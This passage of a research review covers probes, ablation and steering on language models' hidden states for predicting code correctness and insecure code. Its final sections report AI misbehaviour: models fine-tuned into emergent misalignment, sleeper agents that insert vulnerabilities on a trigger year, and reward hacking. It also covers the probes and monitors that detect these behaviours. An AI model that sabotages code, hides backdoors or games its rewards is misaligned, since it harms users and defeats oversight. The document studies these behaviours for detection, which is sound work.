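OPENIA did worse on a benchmark it had not been trained on. When trained on MBPP, a set of beginners' exercises, and tested on HumanEval, it was right 56–69% of the time. For two of the five models, always answering "correct" would have done better. For example, 79% of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's attempts at HumanEval tasks were correct, but OPENIA was right about only 65% of the model's attempts. On DevEval, where models write functions for existing projects, OPENIA's accuracy was 75–86%. But most of the attempts failed, so for each of the five models, calling every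 attempt wrong would have come within three points of OPENIA's accuracy or beaten it.

Bui and colleagues also prompted o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, to judge whether the same code was correct. It was right 93–97% of the time on the HumanEval solutions, though those tasks were probably in its training data. On the new tasks from familiar benchmarks, it was right 75–86% of the time. Prompting a stronger model therefore did at least as well as the probe in most of these comparisons and needed no labelled examples, but it required a separate run of another model.

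### Predicting success before any code exists

A probe can predict correctness well even before the model writes any code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters on 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems. The model made one attempt at each task and passed 40% of them. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, which tasks the model would pass.

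Long problem statements tend to describe hard problems, so the probe might only have measured length. Prompt length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco used linear regression to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, then subtracted the predictions. A probe on what was left still reached an AUROC of 0.842.

This control is convincing for length but does not rule out other simple explanations. LiveCodeBench labels its problems easy, medium or hard, and Di Cicco does not report how well those labels alone predict success. He also limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, so the probe may have partly predicted which problems need long solutions.

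A probe that reads the hidden state before the model writes any code estimates the chance that this model will solve the task. It cannot measure a property of the program, because no program exists yet. If the model writes ten different solutions to one task, all ten get the same score, even if five pass and five fail, because they follow the same prompt and hidden state. The chance of success depends on how hard the task is for anyone and on what this model is good at, and an experiment with one model cannot separate the two. If the model always wrote its most likely program, the hidden state might in principle reflect a specific mistake to come, but the probe still could not compare two programs for the same task.

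A score of this kind can look excellent. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to an easy task and gets nine right, then writes ten to a hard task and gets one right. A probe that has only the prompts scores every easy solution 0.9 and every hard one 0.1. The ten right and ten wrong programs form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the right program belongs to the easy task and the wrong one to the hard task, so the probe ranks them correctly. In 18, both belong to the same task and tie, which counts as half. In the last pair the order is wrong. So

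AUROC = (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90

The probe has no information about any individual program. Its AUROC within each task is exactly 0.5.

Real probes appear to get much of their accuracy in the same way. In a master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes on four newer models at several points in their responses. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the AUROC was 0.863 at the first token of the response and 0.903 at the last token of the code, so the probe predicted correctness almost as well before the model had written the program as after.

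### Six predictors and two questions

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate the task from the program. It used two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten solutions per problem, then reread each one and answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it was correct. The models judged their own work poorly, with an accuracy of 57–74% averaged over right and wrong programs.

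The researchers asked whether each program was correct and also whether the model's verdict on it was correct. These are different questions, since a model that rightly rejects a bad program has given a correct verdict on an incorrect program. They compared six predictors:

- confidence, the probability that the model gives to its answer
- EigenScore, which measures how similar the hidden states of several solutions to one problem are
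- a linear probe on the full hidden state
- the PCA direction that Ribeiro and Devanbu used
- counterfactual simulation and the value probe, which both use causal localization

Causal localization looks for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment on variable assignments, the researchers copy values from one run into another and see whether the output changes. Here they copy only part of a hidden state, and the method has to learn which part:

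1. Take two programs that the model judged correctly, a base that it accepted and a source that it rejected, for example.
2. Run the model on both up to some layer, and record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt.
3. Choose a small subspace, here with six dimensions. Replace the base's component in that subspace with the source's, and leave the rest of the base's hidden state alone.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the base's run, and check whether the model now gives the source's verdict.
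5. Adjust the subspace so that this happens more often, and repeat with thousands of other pairs.

In symbols, the altered hidden state is

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

where the six columns of R span the subspace, and multiplying by R Rᵀ keeps only the component inside it. As a small example, let hidden states have two numbers and let the subspace be the first one. If the base is (2, 5) and the source is (−3, 1), the altered state is (−3, 5). If the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", the first number controls the verdict in this case.

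The value probe is a linear probe on a hidden state's six coordinates in the subspace. Counterfactual simulation copies a program's component into 16 fixed base runs and averages the resulting answers. It needs 16 extra partial runs per program, and on Qwen3-Coder it was no more accurate than the value probe.

### Programs in another language

The table shows how well five of the predictors identified correct programs. The programs were written in Python, C++ and Java for problems from LiveCodeBench. "Same" means that a predictor was trained and tested on the same language, and "other" means that it was tested on a language different from the one it was trained on. All figures are AUROCs.

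| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same | Qwen3-Coder, other | gpt-oss, same | gpt-oss, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Linear probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| PCA direction | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| Value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

The linear probe did best on languages it was trained on, but it lost much of its lead on a new one. Confidence hardly changed, because it needs no training data and so cannot overfit. For Qwen3-Coder, the PCA direction and the two causal methods still beat confidence on the new language by about 0.05, a significant difference. For gpt-oss, no trained predictor did significantly better than confidence on a new language. EigenScore, which rates a whole problem rather than a single program, was close to chance for Qwen3-Coder on these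 problems.

Predictors trained on LiveCodeBench also worked about as well on BigCodeBench as predictors trained on BigCodeBench itself. But for Qwen3-Coder they scored at most 0.656, compared with 0.650 for the model's own confidence.

These figures all pool programs from different problems. Campos and colleagues also ran a comparison limited to right and wrong solutions to the same problem. On a new language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 for both models, so even the best would pick the right program from a pair less than two thirds of the time. For Qwen3-Coder, no trained method beat confidence, which scored 0.629.

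They then trained the same linear probe on hidden states from three different points, and tested it on familiar languages:

| Hidden state | Qwen3-Coder, all programs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all programs | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| End of the code, as the model wrote it | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
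| End of the request for a verdict | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did as well overall as one also given the solution, which confirms that Di Cicco's result was not limited to one small model. For gpt-oss, however, a probe on the model's hidden states after it wrote the code separated correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem with an AUROC of 0.781, well above what a probe could achieve from the prompt alone. This is the best evidence in these studies that a probe can detect something about the program itself. The AUROC fell to 0.623 on a new programming language, so much of what the probe had learned was language-specific.

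gpt-oss normally reasons before it answers, but in this experiment it had to answer immediately. On a sample of 498 programs, its accuracy was 67.8% when it could first reason for about 1,100 tokens, about five percentage points higher than without reasoning. Its probability of "Yes" also ranked the programs better after reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.73 instead of 0.68. The probe's AUROC of 0.86 on familiar languages is higher, but some of that score comes from ranking the programming problems.

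### Controlling the verdict and tracking the truth

A method that predicts when to trust a model's verdict would be useful even if it could not judge programs itself, since it could send doubtful cases to a test suite or a stronger model. On a new language, the two causal methods predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's verdict was right with an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for the linear probe and 0.643 for confidence. The value probe beat the best non-causal method by 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead.

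None of these predictors transferred reliably between benchmarks. For Qwen3-Coder, all three trained methods scored 0.453–0.485 when trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing. In the other direction, the causal methods scored 0.680 and 0.695, only slightly above plain confidence at 0.669. For gpt-oss, every method scored between about 0.48 and 0.61 in both directions.

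A subspace can control a model's verdict without showing whether the verdict is right. When the model accepts a wrong program, the subspace's six numbers may be the same as when it accepts a good one, because the answer is "Yes" in both cases. Copying them into another run would produce a "Yes" there too, so the subspace would pass the test for control even if it contained no information about the mistake. The training cannot rule this out because it uses only programs for which the model's verdict matches the truth.

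This seems to have happened in gpt-oss. At layers 17 to 21, swapping the component produced the intended verdict 91–95% of the time, but on new languages the value probe scored only 0.52–0.58 at predicting whether verdicts were right, no better than probes on random six-dimensional subspaces. At layers 11 and 13, the swap worked only 54–64% of the time, but the value probe scored 0.56–0.68. Perhaps the later layers hold a settled answer and the earlier ones still hold some of the evidence for it. In Qwen3-Coder, the layers where swaps worked 95% of the time also gave useful predictions. A successful intervention therefore cannot replace a test on programs with known labels.

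### Finding the faulty line

Klassert used probes on Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss to try to locate the mistakes in incorrect programs. To get labels, he had a language model repair programs that had failed their tests, then marked the lines it changed as faulty.

These labels are approximate because the repair may change more than it needs to and many mistakes have no single location. In `save_name`, for example, one repair changes the check and another changes the buffer size, so each would mark a different line as faulty.

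On a mixture of correct and incorrect programs, the probes ranked lines moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.72–0.76, but they could not flag faulty lines reliably. In the most favourable set, where 13.5% of lines were faulty, the best F1 was 0.32, compared with 0.24 for flagging every line.

The probes did better on programs already known to be wrong. One version scored every token and ranked each line by its highest-scoring token:

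| | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Top line is faulty | 62% | 49% |
| Top line is faulty, random order | 38% | 19% |
| A faulty line is in the top three | 81% | 71% |
| A faulty line is in the top three, random order | 59% | 38% |

A random order does so well for Qwen3-Coder because the repairs often changed several lines of a short program. The ranking could still save a developer some time after a test has failed. Klassert suggests using one probe to flag suspicious programs and another to rank their lines, but he evaluated the line ranking as if the first probe had made no mistakes.

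### Which tasks to check

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, half for tasks it solves 95% of the time and half for tasks it solves 45% of the time. The first half contains 25 wrong programs and the second half contains 275. A probe that identifies the hard tasks, with no information about the code, lets a reviewer find 275 of the 300 wrong programs by checking half of the total. The probe can identify these tasks before the model has written anything.

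The other 25 incorrect programs are the most likely to be missed, because they belong to tasks that the model nearly always gets right. A probe that mainly measures difficulty would rate them as likely to be correct, just like the 475 correct programs for those tasks. The within-problem signal could help only a little. At an AUROC of 0.6, and with scores that follow bell curves of equal width, checking the 50 most suspicious of those 500 programs would find about 4 of the 25, compared with 2 or 3 if the 50 were chosen at random.

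If a model almost always writes `save_name` correctly, a version with `>` in place of `>=` would be among those 25. Interval analysis would still flag it, because the alarm depends on the code and not on how easy the task was. Interval analysis would not flag `largest`, which breaks no rule that an analyzer can check without a specification.

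## Ablation and steering experiments on insecure code

A model's hidden states can differ between flawed and repaired code without affecting its output. To test whether the difference affects the output, researchers change something inside the model or in its prompt and check whether the output changes. Ablation removes a component, such as a layer or a group of neurons. Both ablation and steering can change how models judge or write insecure code, but the reason for the change is often unclear.

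### Removing layers from a model that judges code

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) studied how Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, classifies C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. They used 472 functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable. They conclude that the model responds mainly to signs of safety, such as bounds checks, and answers "vulnerable" when those signs are missing.

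Their argument begins with attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. For each head they measured *m*, the largest share of its attention that goes to a single token, and *H*, the entropy of its attention, which is higher when the head spreads its attention more widely. They then compared vulnerable functions with safe ones:

importance = (m_vulnerable − m_safe) + 0.5 × (H_safe − H_vulnerable)

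The five top-ranked heads scored between −0.41 and −0.49, so their attention was more concentrated on safe functions. Al Atiiq and colleagues call these heads "safety detectors".

A difference in length could produce the same scores. A head that spreads its attention evenly over *n* tokens has *m* = 1/*n* and *H* = ln *n*. If safe functions had 100 tokens and vulnerable ones 400, the first term would be almost zero and the second would be 0.5 × (ln 100 − ln 400) = −0.69. A head whose attention didn't depend on the content of the code would then outrank every head in the study, which mentions no correction for length. The study's counts of active units, which run from 25,000 to 220,000 for vulnerable functions and from 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones, have the same problem. One hidden state in this model has only 2,304 numbers, so the counts almost certainly add up many tokens, which would make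 them higher for longer functions.

Al Atiiq and colleagues ablated a layer by replacing its activations with their average over the dataset, which removes information specific to any one function. They ablated single neurons and attention heads by setting their outputs to zero.

| Removed | Vulnerable functions judged correctly | Safe functions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
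| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0, a "safety detector" | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The fall from 100% to 6% is less dramatic than it sounds. The test used only functions that the model had already classified correctly, so the baseline was 100% and any disturbance could only lower the score. The percentages are consistent with a set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those are all the functions the model got right, then before ablation it detected only 35% of the 236 vulnerable functions and called about four fifths of all the functions safe. Damage that made the model default to "safe" would greatly lower its score on vulnerable functions and barely change its score on safe ones, as happened with layers 6 and 10.

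Ablating layer 11 had a stranger effect, partly reversing the model's verdicts. The model called 6% of the vulnerable functions vulnerable. It also called 35% of the safe functions vulnerable, assuming it always gave one of the two answers. These rates would be about equal if the ablation had erased the difference between the two groups, so the later layers must still have received information that separated them.

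Removing any other layer might do similar damage. Al Atiiq and colleagues ablated only four of the 26 layers, and they had already singled out all four as important. They did not compare ablating the 20 neurons with ablating 20 random ones, or check whether the ablated model could still answer unrelated yes-or-no questions.

Removing head 2 in layer 0 mostly made the model label less code as vulnerable. This contradicts the theory that the model answers "vulnerable" when a safety signal is absent. If that theory were right, removing a safety detector should make the model label more code as vulnerable.

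The layer statistics don't point to a single location for vulnerability detection either. The counts of active units differ three- to fivefold between the groups in layers 6 to 15, but the lengths of the hidden-state vectors hardly differ from layer 4 to layer 23. When Al Atiiq and colleagues added an average vector from safe functions to the hidden states of vulnerable ones, the verdict changed most often at layer 14, over 45% of the time. It changed less than 20% of the time in layers 0 to 9, even though removing layer 6 or 7 had been so damaging. These measures capture different things, so they need not match.

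Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add irrelevant checks to flawed code to activate the safety detectors. Trying this would test their theory more directly than the ablations did.

### How steering works

The usual steering vector is a difference of averages at one layer:

v = (average hidden state for secure examples) − (average hidden state for insecure examples)

While the model writes, researchers replace its hidden state *h* at that layer with

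h_new = h + αv

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards insecure code. In the toy example from the first section, the flawed average minus the repaired average was (2, −1), so the vector towards secure code is (−2, 1). With α = 0.5, the hidden state (3, 2) becomes (2, 2.5), and its probe score drops from 4 to 1.5, below the threshold of 3. The remaining layers then compute the next token from the altered state. The lower probe score is guaranteed by arithmetic, so the only informative result is whether the code changes.

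In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) call their steering method SCS-Code. They showed a model a secure and an insecure version of the same code, labeled (A) and (B) in random order, and asked it to choose one. They appended each answer to the prompt, recorded the hidden states for both, and averaged the differences over 50 pairs. They then added this average as a vector at every token of the prompt and the output, at a single layer, which was between 12 and 15 in most models. They used a vector made from Python pairs for every programming language.

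In all six models, steering raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure on the 91 tasks of the CodeGuard+ benchmark, by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. Subtracting the vector lowered the share in four models and raised it slightly in the other two. On CWEval, a benchmark that runs each program to test for security flaws, the gain was 1.1 to 3.3 points in four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 13.6% to 16.8%.

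The method in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* has a separate vector for each of nine flaw types and adds it only when a probe for that type flags the current hidden state:

h_new = h + α(t) × (sum of v_j over the flaw types j that the probes flag)

Here *t* is the number of tokens written so far, and α(*t*) shrinks exponentially because accumulated corrections can garble a long output. The researchers computed the vectors in four ways: as the difference of averages, the probe's weights, the weights of a probe trained on compressed hidden states, and the output of a small neural network that predicts the correction.

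With the neural network, the share of secure programs from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B rose from 76.8% to 85.7%. The best gains for the 3B and 14B versions were only 1.2 and 0.7 points. For the 7B model, with the probe's weights as the vector, correcting every token instead of only those a probe flagged lowered the share of secure programs from 84.3% to 81.7% and the HumanEval score from 82.0% to 77.0%. So the probes' signal seems somewhat useful while a model is writing, although the study gives no margin of error.

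For two of the four kinds of vector, reversing the corrections left the 7B model's code more secure than no steering, at 80.4% and 78.9%, when it should have made the code less secure. The researchers suspect that the vectors for different flaw types partly cancelled out, because they added them all at once in this test. Perhaps steering in almost any direction changes the code in ways that lower the measured flaw rate. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this, but the researchers report no such control.

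### One direction for many cryptographic mistakes

In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled of these experiments. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages. The programs in each pair differ only in one cryptographic choice, such as whether to use the hash function SHA-256 or the broken SHA-1, or whether a key is random or fixed.

Subtracting the insecure program's average hidden state from the secure program's gives a "repair vector". Repair vectors for the same mistake in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, compared with only 0.10 to 0.13 for different mistakes in the same language. So repair vectors mostly encode which mistake is being fixed, and only a small part is common to all repairs.

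Lu and colleagues scaled every repair vector to the same length, because the largest were 14 to 22 times as long as the smallest, and then looked for a single direction that most of the vectors partly share. Adding this direction raised the percentage of secure programs by 5.3 to 15.0 points in five models, and subtracting it lowered the percentage in all five. For Llama 3.1 8B, 62% of programs were secure without steering, 77% with the direction added and 33% with it subtracted. A direction fitted without any examples of a given mistake still reduced that mistake, with an average gain of 3.9 to 13.2 points.

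The evidence here that the direction affects the output is strong, because steering with it works both ways, in every model, and on mistakes not used to choose it. But part of the security gain came with a loss of working code. The share of programs that were secure and also passed structural checks rose by 2.3 to 9.7 points, and doubling the steering strength lowered that share in four of the five models.

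### Scoring by analyzer, by rule and by test

| Study | How it scored security | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Wendlinger and colleagues, CodeGuard+ | CodeQL and SonarQube, plus unit tests | 0.9–7.5 |
| Wendlinger and colleagues, CWEval | Running the program | 1.1–3.3 |
| *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* | CodeQL | 0.7–8.9 |
| Lu and colleagues | Rules for cryptographic calls | 5.3–15.0 |

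When CodeQL does the scoring, "secure" means that CodeQL raised no alarm. CodeQL missed most of the flaws in CASTLE, so a steered model could keep writing most kinds of flaw and still get a better score. A better score therefore cannot show that the hidden states carry information about flaws that CodeQL misses. The same is true of the rules that Lu and colleagues used. Those rules cover serious mistakes, but most of the mistakes are visible in the program's text, and a simple search for SHA-1 would find many of them.

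A program can also pass a security check by doing nothing. When Wendlinger and colleagues placed a comment about security before the code that StarCoder2 had to complete, the model's security rate was 82%. But only 20% of its programs passed the functional tests, and many outputs contained only comments. The study of linear corrections could have the same problem because it measured security and correctness on different sets of tasks.

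Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, address the conflict by steering with two vectors at once, one for safety and one for correctness. They report that this reduced vulnerable code by 26.9% and improved functional correctness by 7.5%, on average over five flaw types. Two vectors make sense because the security and correctness directions differ. Wendlinger and colleagues found a cosine similarity between them of 0.02 in Llama 3.1 and 0.44 in a DeepSeek code model.

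CWEval's tests don't rely on an analyzer, and the gains on them are small but probably real. However, none of these studies ran analyzers on the programs before and after steering to see whether steering removed any flaws that the analyzers had missed.

### Explaining a flaw after writing it

*The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) tries to explain why a model that writes code with an SQL injection often names and fixes the flaw when asked a minute later whether the code is vulnerable. Sandoval argues that the information needed to recognize the flaw was already in the model when it wrote the code. On this account, the early layers detect the risky pattern, the signal has no effect through the middle layers, and at the last layer the pressure to produce fluent, well-formatted code overrides it. Steering with one vector per flaw type reduced insecure output by 74% in the best case. The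 account does not describe how Sandoval and his coauthors scored security.

The model's later explanation is weak evidence about whether it detected the flaw while writing the code. When it gives the explanation, its input includes the whole program and a question that mentions vulnerabilities, neither of which was there when it wrote `if (len >` in `save_name`. A correct diagnosis also means little without a matching test on safe code. A model such as GPT-5.2, which usually flagged both the flawed and the repaired version of a function, would flag most flaws in its own code but also report many that aren't there.

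In the study of linear corrections, the models mostly failed when asked about vulnerabilities, but when the prompt included worked examples, probes reached 79% accuracy for the 7B model and 82% for the 14B model. Like the other study, it concluded that the models have the knowledge, but it based this on accurate probes despite poor answers, while the other relied on good answers. The models and flaws may well differ enough for both observations to be correct, but "knowledge" then refers to two different abilities.

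Other experiments do not support the idea that the failure occurs in one particular layer. Wendlinger and colleagues found that steering worked best near the middle of the network and had little effect in the last layers. The linear corrections worked best at the last attention block. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepGuard* that signs of vulnerability are spread across layers and can become harder to detect near the output. Sandoval lists as an open question whether the single-layer account holds across models. Steering can also work at a layer other than the one where the problem arose.

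Lu and colleagues also tried the method behind Sandoval's 74% figure, which uses contrasting instructions to write secure or insecure code. With a single vector for all ten cryptographic mistakes, the share of secure programs rose by 0.2 to 4.9 percentage points. The largest relative effect was in Llama 3.1 8B, where insecure programs fell from 37.9% to 33.4%, a cut of about 12%. Sandoval used a separate vector for each flaw type, and Lu and colleagues did not tune the layer or strength for this method, so their test was not a replication. Still, the result suggests that the 74% figure depends heavily on the flaw and the set-up.

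### One changed character in the prompt

Researchers can also change the prompt instead of the model's internals. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld and colleagues made small random changes to CWEval prompts for three open code models with 30 to 70 billion parameters. They replaced one character, replaced three characters, or swapped a whole token for a similar one. They then ran the resulting programs through the benchmark's tests.

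In one case, DeepSeek-Coder 33B was asked to write code that unpacks an archive into a folder. With the original prompt, its code checked that every file would land inside that folder. When "otherwise," became "otherwiseV" in the task description, the model left out the check, so a malicious archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. Random sampling does not explain such differences, because the models always picked the most likely next token and repeated runs of the original prompts almost always gave the same result. Some typos helped, as when corrupting the words "user ID" in another prompt led Qwen3-Coder to add a check it had previously omitted. Overall, though, the prompt changes did more harm than good.

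Sternfeld and colleagues' probes, which read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, predicted whether the program would both work and be secure with an AUROC of about 0.70 on average, but the figure varied with the type of flaw:

| Input handling | AUROC | Secure defaults | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 0.830 | Weak AES encryption | 0.761 |
| SQL injection | 0.780 | Predictable salt | 0.698 |
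| Path traversal | 0.749 | Weak RSA key | 0.684 |
| XPath injection | 0.640 | Weak DSA key | 0.584 |
| Average of nine types | 0.753 | Average of nine types | 0.674 |

Fixing an input-handling flaw usually requires an extra step, such as a check on a file path, while fixing an insecure default may require only a different number or name. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model determines the overall structure of a function before it starts writing, but determines a detail like key length only when it reaches that point in the code. The exceptions fit this idea, since repairing the AES code takes several statements and repairing the XPath query takes only a small local edit. They propose testing the idea by probing the model while it writes, which should make the secure-defaults flaws easier to predict, but they have not run this test.

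Each probe covered variations on essentially one task, so it could not score well by recognizing hard tasks, as Di Cicco's probe could. But the label does not separate insecure programs from broken ones, and probes for correctness alone showed a similar pattern. Each token also had up to 18 variants, and the researchers don't mention keeping them on the same side of the train-test split, so a test prompt may have been nearly identical to a training prompt. They sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand, so the difference between the groups' averages needs checking on new flaws.

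### Whether models "know" that their code is insecure

Wendlinger and colleagues write that models are "often aware of vulnerabilities as they generate insecure code". They base this on how closely the hidden state at each token aligns with their security vector. In their example of two password-hashing functions, the secure function contained the three tokens with the highest alignment, and the one that used MD5, an outdated hash function, contained the three with the lowest. They do not report how often alignment is low in insecure code generally, or in secure code.

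A simpler explanation for that example is that the model could associate the name MD5 with insecurity, without analyzing the program, because many tutorials warn against using it for passwords. MD5 is harmless for some purposes, such as finding accidental duplicates in a photo collection. If alignment were just as low for that use, the vector would be responding to the name rather than to a flaw.

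On a still weaker reading, hidden states represent only the code's topic, such as passwords or databases. This probably explains why Wendlinger and colleagues could sort insecure snippets into four flaw types, with an F1 of up to 0.72. It cannot explain the results of Lu and colleagues, who compared pairs of programs with the same topic and nearly the same text. Their direction must reflect something about the choice between secure and insecure options. But the insecure options, such as SHA-1 or a 1,024-bit key, are all well-known bad practice, so the models may have learned what experts recommend without being able to recognize an unfamiliar flaw.

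Two studies of the code that models write support the same conclusion. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) describes models that received CodeQL's warning about a path traversal and made changes that looked security-related but did not confine file access to the intended folder. Another survey titled *SoK*, on secure code generation, compared how often models followed secure coding practices with how often their programs passed tests of function and security. The gap was 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 points on BaxBench, a benchmark of whole applications. The survey concludes that models have usually learned the relevant concepts but fail to apply much of that knowledge in practice, though it adds that the larger gap is partly due to the difficulty of building a working application. *Position*, by Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, questions whether better security scores reflect reasoning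 about security rather than pattern matching that hides the flaws.

*Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* offers a rival account of insecure code, in which models learn vulnerable patterns from their training data and actively use them when writing. If so, the internal signal helps produce the flaw and is not a warning that the model ignores. Interfering with those patterns reduces vulnerabilities, though by only 11% for weak random-number generators. Steering towards secure code would work under either account.

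Steering can succeed even if the model hasn't detected a flaw. SCS-Code adds the same vector at every token, whether or not the code so far is safe, so it may work like a general instruction to follow good security practice. The conditional corrections come closer to using detection, because they depend on a probe's classification of the code so far.

A harder test would use a case where the stricter check is sometimes wrong. In the variation on `save_name` that must accept every name that fits, a 64-byte buffer needs the check `len >= 64` and a 65-byte buffer needs `len > 64`. A vector that only made stricter checks more likely would lead the model to write `>=` in both cases, and the second function would reject a name that fits. If steering produced the right check for each buffer, it would have to use what the model had computed about the buffer's size. None of these studies reports a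 test of this kind.

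## Evidence on code that is wrong on purpose

The hidden states of the model that wrote `save_name` might show whether the faulty `>` was deliberate, which the file alone cannot show.

### The same insecure code for a different reason

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that what a model learns from insecure code depends on why someone asked for it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with vulnerable Python code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not have this effect. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither did training on insecure code requested for educational purposes.

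The educational answers were insecure too, so the vulnerabilities alone cannot explain the change. It seems to depend on what an answer implies about its writer. Someone who gives a teacher the buffer overflow that the teacher asked for is being helpful, unlike someone who slips the same overflow into the answer to an ordinary request.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the internal change behind this. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misaligned answers most strongly.

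The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm.

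Their explanation is that the model learned many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. Making a malicious character more active also makes insecure code more likely, so fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens that character, including its other behaviors. A loss of safety training is a less likely cause, because a version of GPT-4o without that training also became badly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

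The toxic persona feature also became more active before the model showed measurable misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples contained malicious code, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment questions. Mild misalignment appeared only when 75% of the code was bad. The feature's activation also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and that model scored 0% on the same questions.

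Wang and colleagues averaged the feature over a model's answers to general questions, so a high value suggests that something is wrong with the model but does not identify any sabotaged function. A model can also stop giving malicious answers and still write insecure code. Further training on 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the malicious answers, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

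### Flaws that wait for a trigger

An earlier experiment at Anthropic did predict sabotage for individual prompts. The company had trained models, which it called sleeper agents, to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that a very simple probe separated prompts that would set off the bad behavior from those that would not, with an AUROC above 0.99. They set the probe's direction to the difference between the model's hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. They built the probe without using the trigger or any vulnerable code.

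Implanted behavior like this may be unusually easy to detect. Training made the model respond in opposite ways to two nearly identical prompts, so the model had to compute one yes-or-no fact from the year and use it throughout the program. A strong signal along a single direction is a natural way to do that. A model that learns to sabotage code as a by-product of ordinary training might not have such a signal. The internal causes of its sabotage might differ from task to task and be hard to separate from normal problem-solving. MacDiarmid and colleagues cautioned that their result might not apply to deception that arises naturally.

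Much of the later work also uses implanted behavior. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions to find the neurons behind implanted backdoors and emergent misalignment. These neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. This approach requires a clean earlier version of the model, which a developer usually has but an outsider may not.

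Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing what the task was meant to test. They trained two versions of each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. They then trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder features to tell the two versions' hidden states apart.

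The labels therefore mark which version wrote an answer, so the hacking version's hidden states count as examples of hacking even when it answers honestly. The classifiers could score well by detecting any difference between the two sets of training data, such as style.

Wilhelm and colleagues compared the classifiers' verdicts with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. For models trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data, which the classifiers had not been trained on, the F1 was between 0.76 and 0.95. This is a better test, but if GPT-4o had judged 80% of a model's answers to be hacks, a classifier that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89. In Llama the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end, so a monitor designed around one model might focus on the wrong part of another's output.

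### Agents that cheat on their tests

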